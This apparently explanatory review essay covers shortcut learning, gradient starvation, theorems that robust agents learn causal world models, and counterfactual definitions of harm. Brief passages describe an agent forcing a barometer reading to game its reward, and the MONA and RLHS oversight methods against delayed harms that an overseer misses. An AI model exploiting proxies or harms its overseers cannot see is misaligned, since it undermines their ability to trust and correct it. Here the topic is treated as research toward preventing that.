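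The same team also tested a harm that builds up over time. A simulated user became bored and left if a video recommender repeated similar topics, but the recommender was not given this rule. An ordinary learner averaged 3.8 points per session. When the researchers blocked recommendations that broke an approximate rule from the language model, the average rose to 6.7, or to 13.2 when the rule covered the user's whole viewing history. Blocking with the true rule gave 15.7. The recommender could do better without learning why users left, like a forager following a taboo.

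People can also supply the causal model. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that suggests physical activity. Twelve decisions share one weekly outcome, and any harm from annoying the user takes another week to affect that outcome. The researchers use a diagram of the likely causes to give each decision its own learning signal. If the diagram is wrong, the system will learn from signals that credit the wrong decisions.

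*MONA* (2025) goes further and trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An overseer who considers the longer term provides that reward. The agent can then avoid a delayed harm that the overseer foresees, even though its own objective ignores the future. Training gives the agent no incentive to look for harms that the overseer misses.

Overseers face the same problem when they judge an action before its effects appear. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated later outcomes before they rated an AI consultant's advice. Training on these ratings led to better outcomes for users than training on immediate ratings, in both simulations and experiments with people.

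### Avoidance without understanding

The harmless taboo berry is the clearest reason to doubt that the foragers understood the poison. In the single-object tests, agents from the two-taboo condition avoided both the pink berry and the harmless one. Eating the harmless berry had no effect except to attract punishment, so punishment alone was enough to produce avoidance, and the two taboos work the same way for an agent that has not learned about the poison.

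The agents may still have learned something about the poison. A group that mostly avoids pink berries may get cleaner evidence about them, because an occasional bite stands out against a long run of full rewards. Researchers could test this by switching off the punishment and letting trained agents continue learning. If the agents went back to pink berries even though the poison still reduced their score, their avoidance had depended on the taboo. Another test would be to make a different berry poisonous and see whether the agents adjusted without a new rule.

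On the available evidence, the foragers do not follow the proposed order of learning. Without rules, they exploited the proxy and went no further. A taboo changed their behaviour, but there is no sign that they first learned why pink berries were bad. The groups that improved the wheel also did so without a matching rise in understanding, but they could see the result of each change within seconds.

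The taboo was useful only because the experimenters had put it on the poisonous berry. They also decided which agents were marked and gave agents a large reward for punishing offenders. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how the rules or the motive to enforce them could arise. If the only taboo had been on a harmless berry, the same process would probably have taught agents to avoid that berry, and they would have kept eating the pink ones.

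*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) instead simulates agents that infer rules by watching how others behave, and they can converge on shared rules even when none exist at the start. The agents don't punish violations, because the researchers study how agents learn rules and leave open why they would obey them. Such agreement could spread a useful taboo quickly, but it could spread a useless one just as well unless something connects the rule to the harm.

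## A neural network that learns the shortcut before the rule

The foragers struggled to learn about the poison because its effect came late. A neural network classifier gets its error signal at once, but it can still learn a misleading cue long before the correct rule. A *shortcut feature* is an easy cue that is right for most training examples, and a *core feature* is a harder rule that is right for all of them. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which 95% of the birds appear against the expected background of water or land. The background is the shortcut feature, and the bird's appearance is the core feature.

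Networks learn the shortcut first because they learn strong, simple patterns faster than weak or complicated ones, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Once a network has learned the shortcut, it makes fewer errors, so it has less error left to learn the rule from.

### Why strong patterns come first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) calculates how fast the simplest network with a hidden layer learns. The network multiplies its inputs by one set of weights and multiplies the result by another. A single set of weights could compute the same outputs but would learn differently.

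The calculation splits the associations in the training data into separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs with a combination of outputs. The strength s of a pattern measures how strongly the two go together across the data. To represent the pattern, the network needs a weight w₁ into the hidden layer and a weight w₂ out of it, and their product a = w₁w₂ has to grow from nearly zero to s. Gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

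τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

The time constant τ gets shorter as the learning rate rises. Each weight's rate of change depends on the size of the other weight, so learning is very slow while both are tiny, and every increase speeds up the next. If the two weights start equal, the equations reduce to τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). The product then grows exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to s, and levels off as it approaches s. From a starting value a₀, it reaches half of s at

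t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a starting value of a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final value after about 0.75τ, and a pattern of strength 1 does so after about 2.3τ. At 0.75τ, the weaker pattern has reached only 4% of its final value. A smaller starting value widens the gap. With a₀ = 0.0001, the two times are about 1.3τ and 4.6τ.

The hidden layer creates this order. In a network with a single set of weights, no second weight slows the early changes, and the network is halfway through learning both patterns at about 0.69τ.

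*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the same team's result to how children learn categories, and shows that the order of learning can produce temporary errors. In one example, a network learning the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose learns to distinguish animals from plants before it learns to distinguish birds from fish. In between, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises, because one of the two animals in the data can fly. The prediction falls again with more training on the same data.

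The strength of a pattern measures only association, so the formula gives no advantage to patterns that are correct or causal. Saxe and colleagues also assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated and that the weights started in a special arrangement in which the patterns do not affect one another. Under these assumptions, the network learns a strong pattern first, but this does not hinder it from learning a weak one. But a shortcut and a core feature are correlated, because both predict the label, so one can interfere with the other.

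The network is also linear, so it can't learn many ordinary rules, such as those that depend on how two inputs combine. Researchers still use linear networks as building blocks for analysing more realistic ones, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) does.

### A cue that needs one input and a rule that needs two

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a theorem about such a case. Each example is a list of d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the *exclusive-or* of the first two inputs, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third input agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining inputs are random.

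| First input | Second input | Label | Third input, usually |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The third input is the shortcut, and the exclusive-or of the first two is the core feature. Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label alone, because each label is equally common whether that input is +1 or −1. The average product of the label and the third input is 1 − 2λ, where λ is the fraction of exceptions, so with 10% exceptions the shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. A linear network could learn the shortcut but not the exclusive-or.

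LaBonte and Muthukumar use *majority group* for the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, and *minority group* for the exceptions. A network that copies the third input gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. If 10% of the examples are exceptions, its overall accuracy is 90%.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, if the sum is positive, passes it on through an output weight. Otherwise, the neuron outputs zero. Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions. The training loss is logistic, so an example has little further effect on the weights once the network classifies it correctly with high confidence.

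Training has three phases. In the first, which is very short, gradient descent corrects the signs of the neurons' shortcut weights. A neuron that pushes the answer towards +1 should respond more when the third input is +1, but about half the neurons start with a shortcut weight of the wrong sign.

In the second phase, the shortcut grows exponentially. At each step, a neuron's weight on the third input grows by roughly η(|w| + θ), where w is the current weight, η is the learning rate and θ is the small size of the initial weights. The η|w| term adds an amount proportional to the weight's current size, and the ηθ term adds the same small amount at every step.

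The weights for the rule also compound, but training adds less to them by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic terms. This is because a neuron gets information about the exclusive-or only from examples in which the first two inputs decide whether it is active. At the start of training, the many random inputs usually decide this, and the first two do so in only about one example in √d, or one in a hundred with 10,000 inputs. Nothing suppresses the rule at this stage, but the shortcut's weights grow much faster, and by the end of the phase the network's answers on almost all examples follow the third input.

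The third phase takes up most of training. The shortcut keeps growing, but more slowly, because the network already gets the majority examples right. This drop in error now also suppresses the rule.

LaBonte and Muthukumar ran this process for about as long as the same kind of network needs to learn the exclusive-or when there is no shortcut, a time Margalit Glasgow had worked out earlier. They proved that by then accuracy is almost certainly close to 100% on the majority group and close to 0% on the minority group, and that it approaches these limits as the number of inputs grows.

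### How the shortcut starves the rule

*Gradient starvation* is the suppression of one feature by another that has already removed most of the error. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived a simple formula for its size. They supposed that one part of the network had learned to use the shortcut as well as possible, while the rest had learned almost nothing. The gradient towards the core feature is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the shortcut. (Qiu and colleagues use λ for the share of examples that agree with the shortcut, but the formula is the same either way.)

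Suppose 1% of examples are exceptions. A network that relies on the shortcut does best by giving each answer 99% confidence. Its error is then 0.01 on each majority example and 0.99 on each exception. The average error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, compared with 0.5 for an untrained network, which gives every answer 50% confidence. The push towards the rule is therefore about 4% of its original size, and half of what remains comes from the exceptions.

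The loss on an exception is easy to trace to its source, unlike the harm from the poisoned berry, but there are too few exceptions to change the weights quickly. The 200th exception carries the same information as the first, and the network can keep getting them wrong because most of its answers are right.

The theorem applies only if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. The shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it matches its reliability, and this condition ensures that training ends before that point. The condition applies to a series of problems of growing size, so no single dataset can satisfy or violate it. It rules out an exception rate that stays at 1% as d grows, but 1/log d is still about 7% for a million inputs, so a problem of that size with 1% exceptions may behave much as the theorem describes for the length of training it covers.

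The condition also allows exceptions so rare that none appears in training. The shortcut and the rule then fit the training data equally well, so those data provide no basis for learning the rule instead of the shortcut, however long training lasts.

### When exceptions remain common

If λ stays constant, the network still learns the shortcut first, because the analysis of the early phases does not depend on the condition. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence about what happens next. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the shortcut weights grew past their balance point and then shrank. This weakened the suppression, and several neurons learned the exclusive-or at around step 500, after the network had seen about 2.5 million examples. The network eventually classified both groups correctly.

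The network retained the shortcut after learning the rule. Its neurons split into two groups, one with large weights for the rule and the other with large weights for the shortcut. When the data contained more exceptions, more neurons were in the rule group.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also derived a formula for when the rule overtakes the shortcut in an idealised single neuron. The last column of this table shows the resulting time for a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial rule weight of 0.01, measured from when the shortcut reaches its balance point.

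| Exceptions | Accuracy of the shortcut alone | Remaining push towards the rule | Steps until the rule overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 64% | about 210 |
| 10% | 90% | 36% | about 250 |
| 1% | 99% | 4% | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.4% | about 8,100 |

The delay hardly changes between 20% and 10% exceptions, but it grows steeply once exceptions become rare. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula puts both features in one neuron, while the simulated networks kept them mostly apart. The formula also becomes misleading when the shortcut is weak, because it makes the rule's growth depend on an output weight that the shortcut has built up.

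### Simpler shortcuts and longer delays

Qiu and colleagues found a similar threshold in experiments two years earlier. They used *parity* rules, in which the label depends on whether the number of chosen inputs equal to −1 is odd or even. Exclusive-or is a parity rule with two inputs. In a typical run, the core feature was the parity of ten inputs, and the shortcut was the parity of four others, which matched the label 90% of the time.

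The researchers trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples, in batches of 64 and epochs of 10,000. They counted the epochs until the network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced test data, which means 97.5% of the answers were right. They repeated the experiment 30 times for each setting.

The network took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the shortcut agreed with the label about 80% of the time. Above that level, the number of epochs needed to learn the core feature rose sharply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, which supports the preliminary evidence that a constant share of exceptions is enough for the network to learn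 it if training continues for long enough.

According to the theory, each extra input in a parity rule weakens the gradient towards that rule at the start of training by a factor of roughly the square root of the total number of inputs. The network therefore fully learns a simpler shortcut sooner, and the gradient towards the core feature is reduced for more of training.

Qiu and colleagues also tested *staircase* rules, which add up terms of increasing complexity so that learning an early term helps with the next. On these rules, the network learned parts of the core feature and parts of the shortcut at the same time, rather than in separate phases. They argue that staircase rules resemble real data more closely than parity does, because the loss falls during training in a way similar to real data.

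This overlap undermines common methods such as Just Train Twice, which train a network briefly, assume that the examples it gets wrong are the exceptions, and give those examples more weight in a second round of training. When Qiu and colleagues tried to identify the exceptions this way in the staircase task, the correctly identified exceptions never reached 50% of all the examples that were either guessed or true exceptions.

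A network can also contain information about the rule before it uses that information. Qiu and colleagues froze all but the last layer of partly trained networks and retrained that layer on balanced data. This consistently improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, with the largest gains in networks taken from early in training. The retraining worked mainly by reducing the weight on the neurons that carried the shortcut. A researcher who looked only at the original network's answers would conclude that it learned about the rule later than it did.

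The shortcut tends to remain because some reliance on it still reduces the network's average loss as long as the network is less than certain about the rule. Suppose the shortcut fails on 10% of examples, and each feature's contribution to the answer is measured in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and 2.2 means 90% confidence. The best contribution for the shortcut falls from 2.2 before the network has learned the rule to about 1.1 when the network is very confident in the rule. When the shortcut agreed with the label only about 60% of the time, the network gradually lost it.

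### Cases where the rule comes first

Core features do not always come second. Deng and colleagues studied a small image network in which the shortcut and the core feature were equally simple and differed only in strength. If βₛ is the strength of the shortcut, β_c is the strength of the core feature and α is the share of training examples in which they agree, the shortcut comes first when

β_c³ < βₛ³(2α − 1).

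To meet this condition, a shortcut has to be about 4% stronger than the core feature at 95% agreement, and about 26% stronger at 75% agreement. When the core feature is stronger than the shortcut, the network learns the core feature first, even if exceptions are rare. If the two groups are the same size, the shortcut gets no gradient at the start.

Gradient descent favours whichever feature has the larger early gradient. Networks often learn shortcuts first because "shortcut" usually means a cue that is easy to learn, and because training data often contain few exceptions to them.

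Deng and colleagues used this result to design a training method. The network first trains on a small balanced set of examples, so that it learns the core feature, and the rest of the data is then added gradually. On average, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 2.8% better than with the best earlier method. The method works only if early learning persists. That persistence can also be a drawback, for example when an agent's early goal inhibits a later one.

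### Whether noise in training favours the rule

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary training. They treat each training example as a player in a game. Its "strategy" is the direction in which it pushes the weights, towards a part of the network that handles either the core feature or the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its loss after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread to more examples, and occasionally an example switches strategy at random.

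In this game, the shortcut strategy has the higher payoff when the examples are evenly split between the two strategies, but the core strategy can have the higher payoff when all the examples use it. The shortcut strategy eventually takes over if every update uses the whole training set, whereas the core strategy takes over if each update uses a small random batch. Small batches plausibly have this effect because a few examples with the core strategy sometimes land in the same batch by chance and raise one another's payoffs.

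Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured images of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the correct answer 90% of the time. The network first learned colour, which accounted for about 25% of the variation in the images, compared with about 17% for the digit group. When each update used the full training set, the examples' gradients still separated mainly by colour after training. With batches of 128 examples, they separated mainly by digit.

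Accuracy differed little, at 97.10% with the full set and 98.06% with small batches. Both networks must have learned a good deal about the digits, because colour alone would give only 90%. The test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so this was a weak test of reliance on colour. If every mistake had been on an exception, accuracy on the exceptions would have been 71% with the full set and 81% with small batches.

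This analysis seems to conflict with the exclusive-or theorem, since LaBonte and Muthukumar also train in batches and the shortcut still wins. Several differences in the assumptions explain much of the disagreement:

- **Length of training.** Li and colleagues describe a limit that the network approaches after unlimited training. The exclusive-or theorem covers a fixed period. Both analyses have the shortcut ahead early on.
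- **Size of the batches.** The exclusive-or theorem requires batches so large that their random variation hardly matters. It therefore removes the noise that favours the core strategy in the game.
- **What exists at the start.** Li and colleagues assume that separate parts of the network for the two features have already formed. In the exclusive-or problem the network has to build the part for the rule from nearly nothing, and the shortcut prevents this when exceptions are rare enough.
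- **Repeated examples.** The game uses a finite training set that the network goes over many times. A network that relies on the shortcut then has to memorise the exceptions to fit them all. With fresh examples at every step, it has nothing to memorise.

Li and colleagues use squared error, under which confident correct answers do not lose their influence in the same way as under logistic loss. The push towards the rule still shrinks by the same factor. Once the network makes the best use of the shortcut, its output is (1 − 2λ) times the third input, and the share of the original push that remains is 1 − (1 − 2λ)², which equals 4λ(1 − λ).

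Batch noise does not remove the delay either. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only 64, and shortcuts still delayed learning of the core feature, although the network eventually learned it. This fits a modest version of the game-theoretic result, in which noise helps the network settle on the rule eventually but does not make it learn the rule before the shortcut.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be very hard for a network to reverse course once it has learned too much of the shortcut. They also say the game matches real batches only approximately. A clearer test would train networks on the exclusive-or problem with different batch sizes, keeping the share of exceptions and the number of updates fixed. If noise helps, accuracy on the minority group should rise sooner with smaller batches.

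### A rule that always holds need not be causal

A network that moves from the shortcut to the exclusive-or has learned a better rule, but not necessarily a cause. Suppose a stairwell has a switch at each end, and its lamp lights when exactly one switch is up. An indicator beside each switch shows the switch's position. A network given only the two indicator readings can learn their exclusive-or and predict perfectly whether the lamp is lit, even though the indicators don't cause it to light.

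Suppose someone turns on one indicator by hand. The network predicts that the lamp will change, but the lamp stays the same because the indicators never controlled it. The network's rule was right for every training example, but it fails under an intervention for the same reason the asthma rule does.

Whether the indicator rule counts as a shortcut depends on the definition. Li and colleagues note that some researchers call any feature a shortcut if its link to the label is not causal, which would include the indicators. In their own analysis, they define a feature as core, rather than a shortcut, if it matches the label on every example in the task, as the indicator rule does.

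The network therefore improves on the exceptions by replacing one heuristic with a more accurate one. It has not taken the second step in the hypothesised order, which is learning why the proxy works. If nobody interferes with the indicators during training, nothing pushes the network to learn a causal model, whereas an agent that has to perform well under many such interventions may need one.

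## A theorem on when an agent must have a causal model

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often quote as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their actual result is weaker, and even a regulator that takes the same action in every situation can satisfy it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more precise result about agents whose environment changes. If an agent keeps performing well under a wide enough range of interventions, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment.

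### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a set of variables, some of which cause others. The agent sees some or none of them and makes one decision. A utility function then gives a score based on the decision and some of the variables. *Regret*, written δ, is the best average score any policy could achieve minus the agent's average score. If the best policy averages 10 points and the agent averages 9.5, the agent's regret is 0.5.

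The changes are *local interventions*, which alter one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. They also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another happens otherwise. Someone tells the agent which intervention or mixture applies, and the agent has to choose a policy without further training. The theorem has three main conditions:

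- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its score. Weather forecasting meets this condition, but most robotics does not.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the changes.

If regret is zero, an observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables can recover the causal links and probabilities for everything that influences the utility. If regret is small, errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

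Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. The same model works for any other utility function over the same variables, so an agent that learned it for one purpose could use it for another.

### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a lamp is in one room and a small light is in the next. Each is on 60% of the time, and when one is on, the other is on 90% of the time. Either the small light triggers the lamp or the lamp triggers the small light, and these frequencies fit both equally well.

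The agent sees neither light. It bets on whether the lamp is on, and gets 1 point if it is right. Let p be the probability that the lamp is on after someone forces the small light on. If the small light controls the lamp, p is 0.9. If the lamp controls the small light, forcing the small light on does not affect the lamp, and p stays at 0.6. An agent with zero regret bets "on" in both cases, so we cannot work out p from this bet alone.

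The observer therefore mixes two interventions. With probability q, someone forces the small light on, and otherwise they force the lamp off. The lamp is then on with probability qp. The best bet is "off" while qp is below one half and "on" when it is above, so the agent switches at

q = 1/(2p).

If the agent switches at q = 0.556, p must be 0.9. If it switches at 0.833, p must be 0.6.

The observer then repeats the procedure with the small light forced off. If the small light controls the lamp, the lamp is now on only 15% of the time and the agent bets "off", so the observer mixes in an intervention that forces the lamp on.

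| | Small light controls lamp | Lamp controls small light |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on after forcing small light on | 90% | 60% |
| Agent switches at | q = 0.556 | q = 0.833 |
| Lamp on after forcing small light off | 15% | 60% |
| Agent switches at | q = 0.588 | q = 0.833 |

If the lamp's probability depends on how someone sets the small light, the small light influences the lamp. The observer can then calculate r, the probability that the small light is on when no one sets it. In that case the lamp is on 60% of the time, so 0.9r + 0.15(1 − r) = 0.6, which gives r = 0.6. In larger environments, the observer holds the other variables fixed and repeats these steps, first for the direct causes of the utility and then for the causes of those.

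An agent with a regret of 0.05 may switch a little too early or too late. The observer's estimate of p would then fall between 0.86 and 0.95 if the true value is 0.9, and between 0.57 and 0.63 if it is 0.6. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell the two arrangements apart. But if forcing the small light on raised the lamp's probability only from 60% to 62%, the observer could miss the link.

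When the lamp controls the small light, the agent can bet perfectly without knowing about this link, because the small light does not affect its score. Likewise, if a side effect neither enters the utility nor influences anything that does, an agent can have zero regret without any model of it.

### Is this really a world model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* attracted two objections in an Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*. The first is that the theorem is only about behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, so the information is present, but this does not show that the agent stores it as a distinct internal model or consults such a model when it decides. An enormous table that listed a good policy for every intervention would also meet the theorem's conditions.

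The second objection is that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas this agent receives a description of each change. Richens and Everitt anticipated this, pointing out that an agent that can cope with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement. Coping with unannounced changes therefore requires all the knowledge that coping with announced ones does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no description and have to rely on their memory of their own experience.

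Another serious restriction was the assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed this assumption and proved a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the goal within one unchanging environment, which has a finite number of states and where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is now a failure rate rather than a number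 of points.

The proof again looks for a switch. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of opening a door. The observer asks the agent to try it 100 times, and to commit in advance to one of two outcomes: at most k successes, or more than k. An ideal agent picks "more than k" for small k and changes to "at most k" when k reaches 30, which reveals the probability. If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

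√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. For a failure rate of 90% and goals of 10,001 steps, it is at most about 0.02. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its goals are long. But an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve on its next step even if these probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

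An agent needs less causal knowledge to be competent at new goals than to be competent in new environments. To plan, it needs to know what its actions lead to, but not which of two variables that change at the same moment causes the other. An agent could pursue many goals involving the lamp and the small light without knowing which controls which, as long as nobody rewired them.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, not on every goal.

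Other researchers doubt that real agents need complete models. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be competent at everything in a very large world, so an agent has to model only the transitions that matter for what it does. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) point out that many organisms thrive with little ability to reason from an internal model, and that people often get by with rough and incomplete causal models. Neither argument contradicts the theorems, because these agents would fail on some of the changes or goals that the theorems include. But both arguments suggest that an agent can be useful for a long time before it meets the theorems' conditions.

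### What the theorems leave open about learning

Both theorems describe an agent that has finished training. They hold whether the agent became robust after a thousand training steps or a billion, and whether it began with proxies or was given a causal model, so they cannot confirm or refute the hypothesised order of learning. The formulas for how quickly networks learn shortcuts do describe timing, but the rule those networks eventually learn need not be causal.

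The theorems imply that an agent whose choices do not encode a causal model must perform badly under some intervention. The pneumonia model, for example, would have had high regret as soon as the hospital used it to send asthmatics home. But testing an agent only under its training conditions would not reveal this, because a proxy can be enough for a perfect score there. Nayebi likewise notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

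If the training data fit both arrangements of the lamp and the small light, no amount of training on them can make an agent reliable under interventions on the small light, unless it has other information or assumptions. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions can involve a hidden causal discovery problem.

The 2025 paper comes closest to a result about training in an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the model recovered from their choices was more accurate. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals. However, because the researchers relied on the agents' choices, they could not have detected causal knowledge that an agent had but could not yet act on.

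### Standard algorithms on a confounded task

Experiments on learning agents provide more direct evidence. In Ashton's weather problem, the DQN algorithm learned to force the barometer to read "high", while A2C learned to wait for a genuine high reading. In a second version, the pressure persisted from one period to the next 75% of the time, so the current weather gave the dog another clue.

DQN still made the mistake of pressing the button in all ten runs. In eight, it pressed whenever the reading was low. In the other two, it pressed unless both the barometer and the weather suggested high pressure, which was slightly better. A2C found the best strategy every time. It chose whether to wear the coat according to the barometer, but waited a period if the reading was low and the sun was shining. It averaged 3.58 points, against 0.87 for DQN.

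Ashton suggests that A2C did better than DQN partly because it learns only from the strategy it is currently using, so its rewards reflect its own recent button presses. DQN also learns from stored experience of other strategies. Both algorithms could press the button and see what happened, which shows that being able to intervene does not guarantee that a learner will draw the right conclusion.

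### Learning to experiment by imitation

An agent can also learn how to find causes without intervening during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert. Each episode had a new causal system of five variables. The expert first intervened on each variable to see what it affected, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most.

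In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the test systems, D was the main influence on E. The agent discovered this link through its own interventions and used it to earn close to the maximum reward.

Simple heuristics, such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of the target, could also earn some reward on this task. The researchers compared the agent with two such heuristics and two strategies based on correlations, and the agent matched the expert's choices significantly more closely than any of the four did. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination of five.

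This result is evidence against the view that optimisers always learn proxies first. The agent learned a general procedure for working out causes, and could apply it to a new system before it had any chance to exploit a proxy there. But the expert already had the procedure, just as the people who wrote the foragers' taboo already knew which berry was poisonous. The agent also had to be able to intervene when tested, because watching the variables was not enough. Comparing its choices with the same heuristics at successive checkpoints would show whether it had relied on them earlier in training.

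In a more complex environment, explanations in words also allowed agents to generalise correctly from training data in which the possible causes always occurred together. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could apply causal strategies to new cases when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations. This fits the idea that language models may start a task with the second step partly complete.

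### Plans that emerge during training

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing when a network acquires such knowledge. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the failure shows. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the environment.

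The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the agent's internal activity. For each square, the probes could predict which direction the agent would next enter from and which direction it would next push a box off. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the whole board. The agent extended its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often revised routes that turned out to be blocked.

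To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers altered them. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then changed the agent's internal activity to represent the long route. When they changed the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. This is stronger evidence than the causal world model theorem offers, because it shows that the plans guide the agent's actions.

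The team then tested checkpoints taken every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. For each checkpoint, they measured how accurately the probes could read the plans, and how many more of 1,000 puzzles the agent solved when it had to wait five steps before moving. The two measures rose together. The agent reliably benefited from extra thinking time only once its plans were well formed.

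In this case, the agent seems to have learned the consequences of its actions and started using that knowledge at about the same time, though checkpoints a million steps apart could have missed a short delay. Sokoban also made this easier for the agent because the puzzle is fully visible and has no randomness, and because ruining it lowers the agent's own score, so training directly discourages the harm.

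### A counterfactual definition of harm

Predicting the result of an action is not always enough to know whether the action harms someone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

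| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |

The survival rates are identical, but half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead, such as giving no treatment. If the person would have been no better off, the harm is zero. For an action a with outcome y, and a default action ā that would have led to outcome y*, the harm is the average of

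max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)),

taken over what could have happened to that same person under the default. The expected benefit has the same form with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the total gain in utility. Both treatments gain 30 percentage points, as 30 − 0 and 40 − 10. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them.

This comparison is *counterfactual*, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A perfect trial would show that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment 2. Those survival rates are consistent with a harm of 0%, if the drug kills only people who would have died anyway, or 20%, if it kills only people who would have lived. The 10% figure assumes that the drug kills both kinds of patient at the same rate.

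To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, so a larger λ makes the agent more averse to harm. They tested this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to clinical trial data. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in average effect came with large increases in harm, and a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how individual patients differ, which the trial averages cannot fully determine.

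A designer might try to avoid harm more simply, by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. An agent with this objective would choose treatment 1. Suppose the treatments swap mechanisms in a new population, so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 kills none. Survival is still 80% for both, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, even if it retrains on data from the new population.

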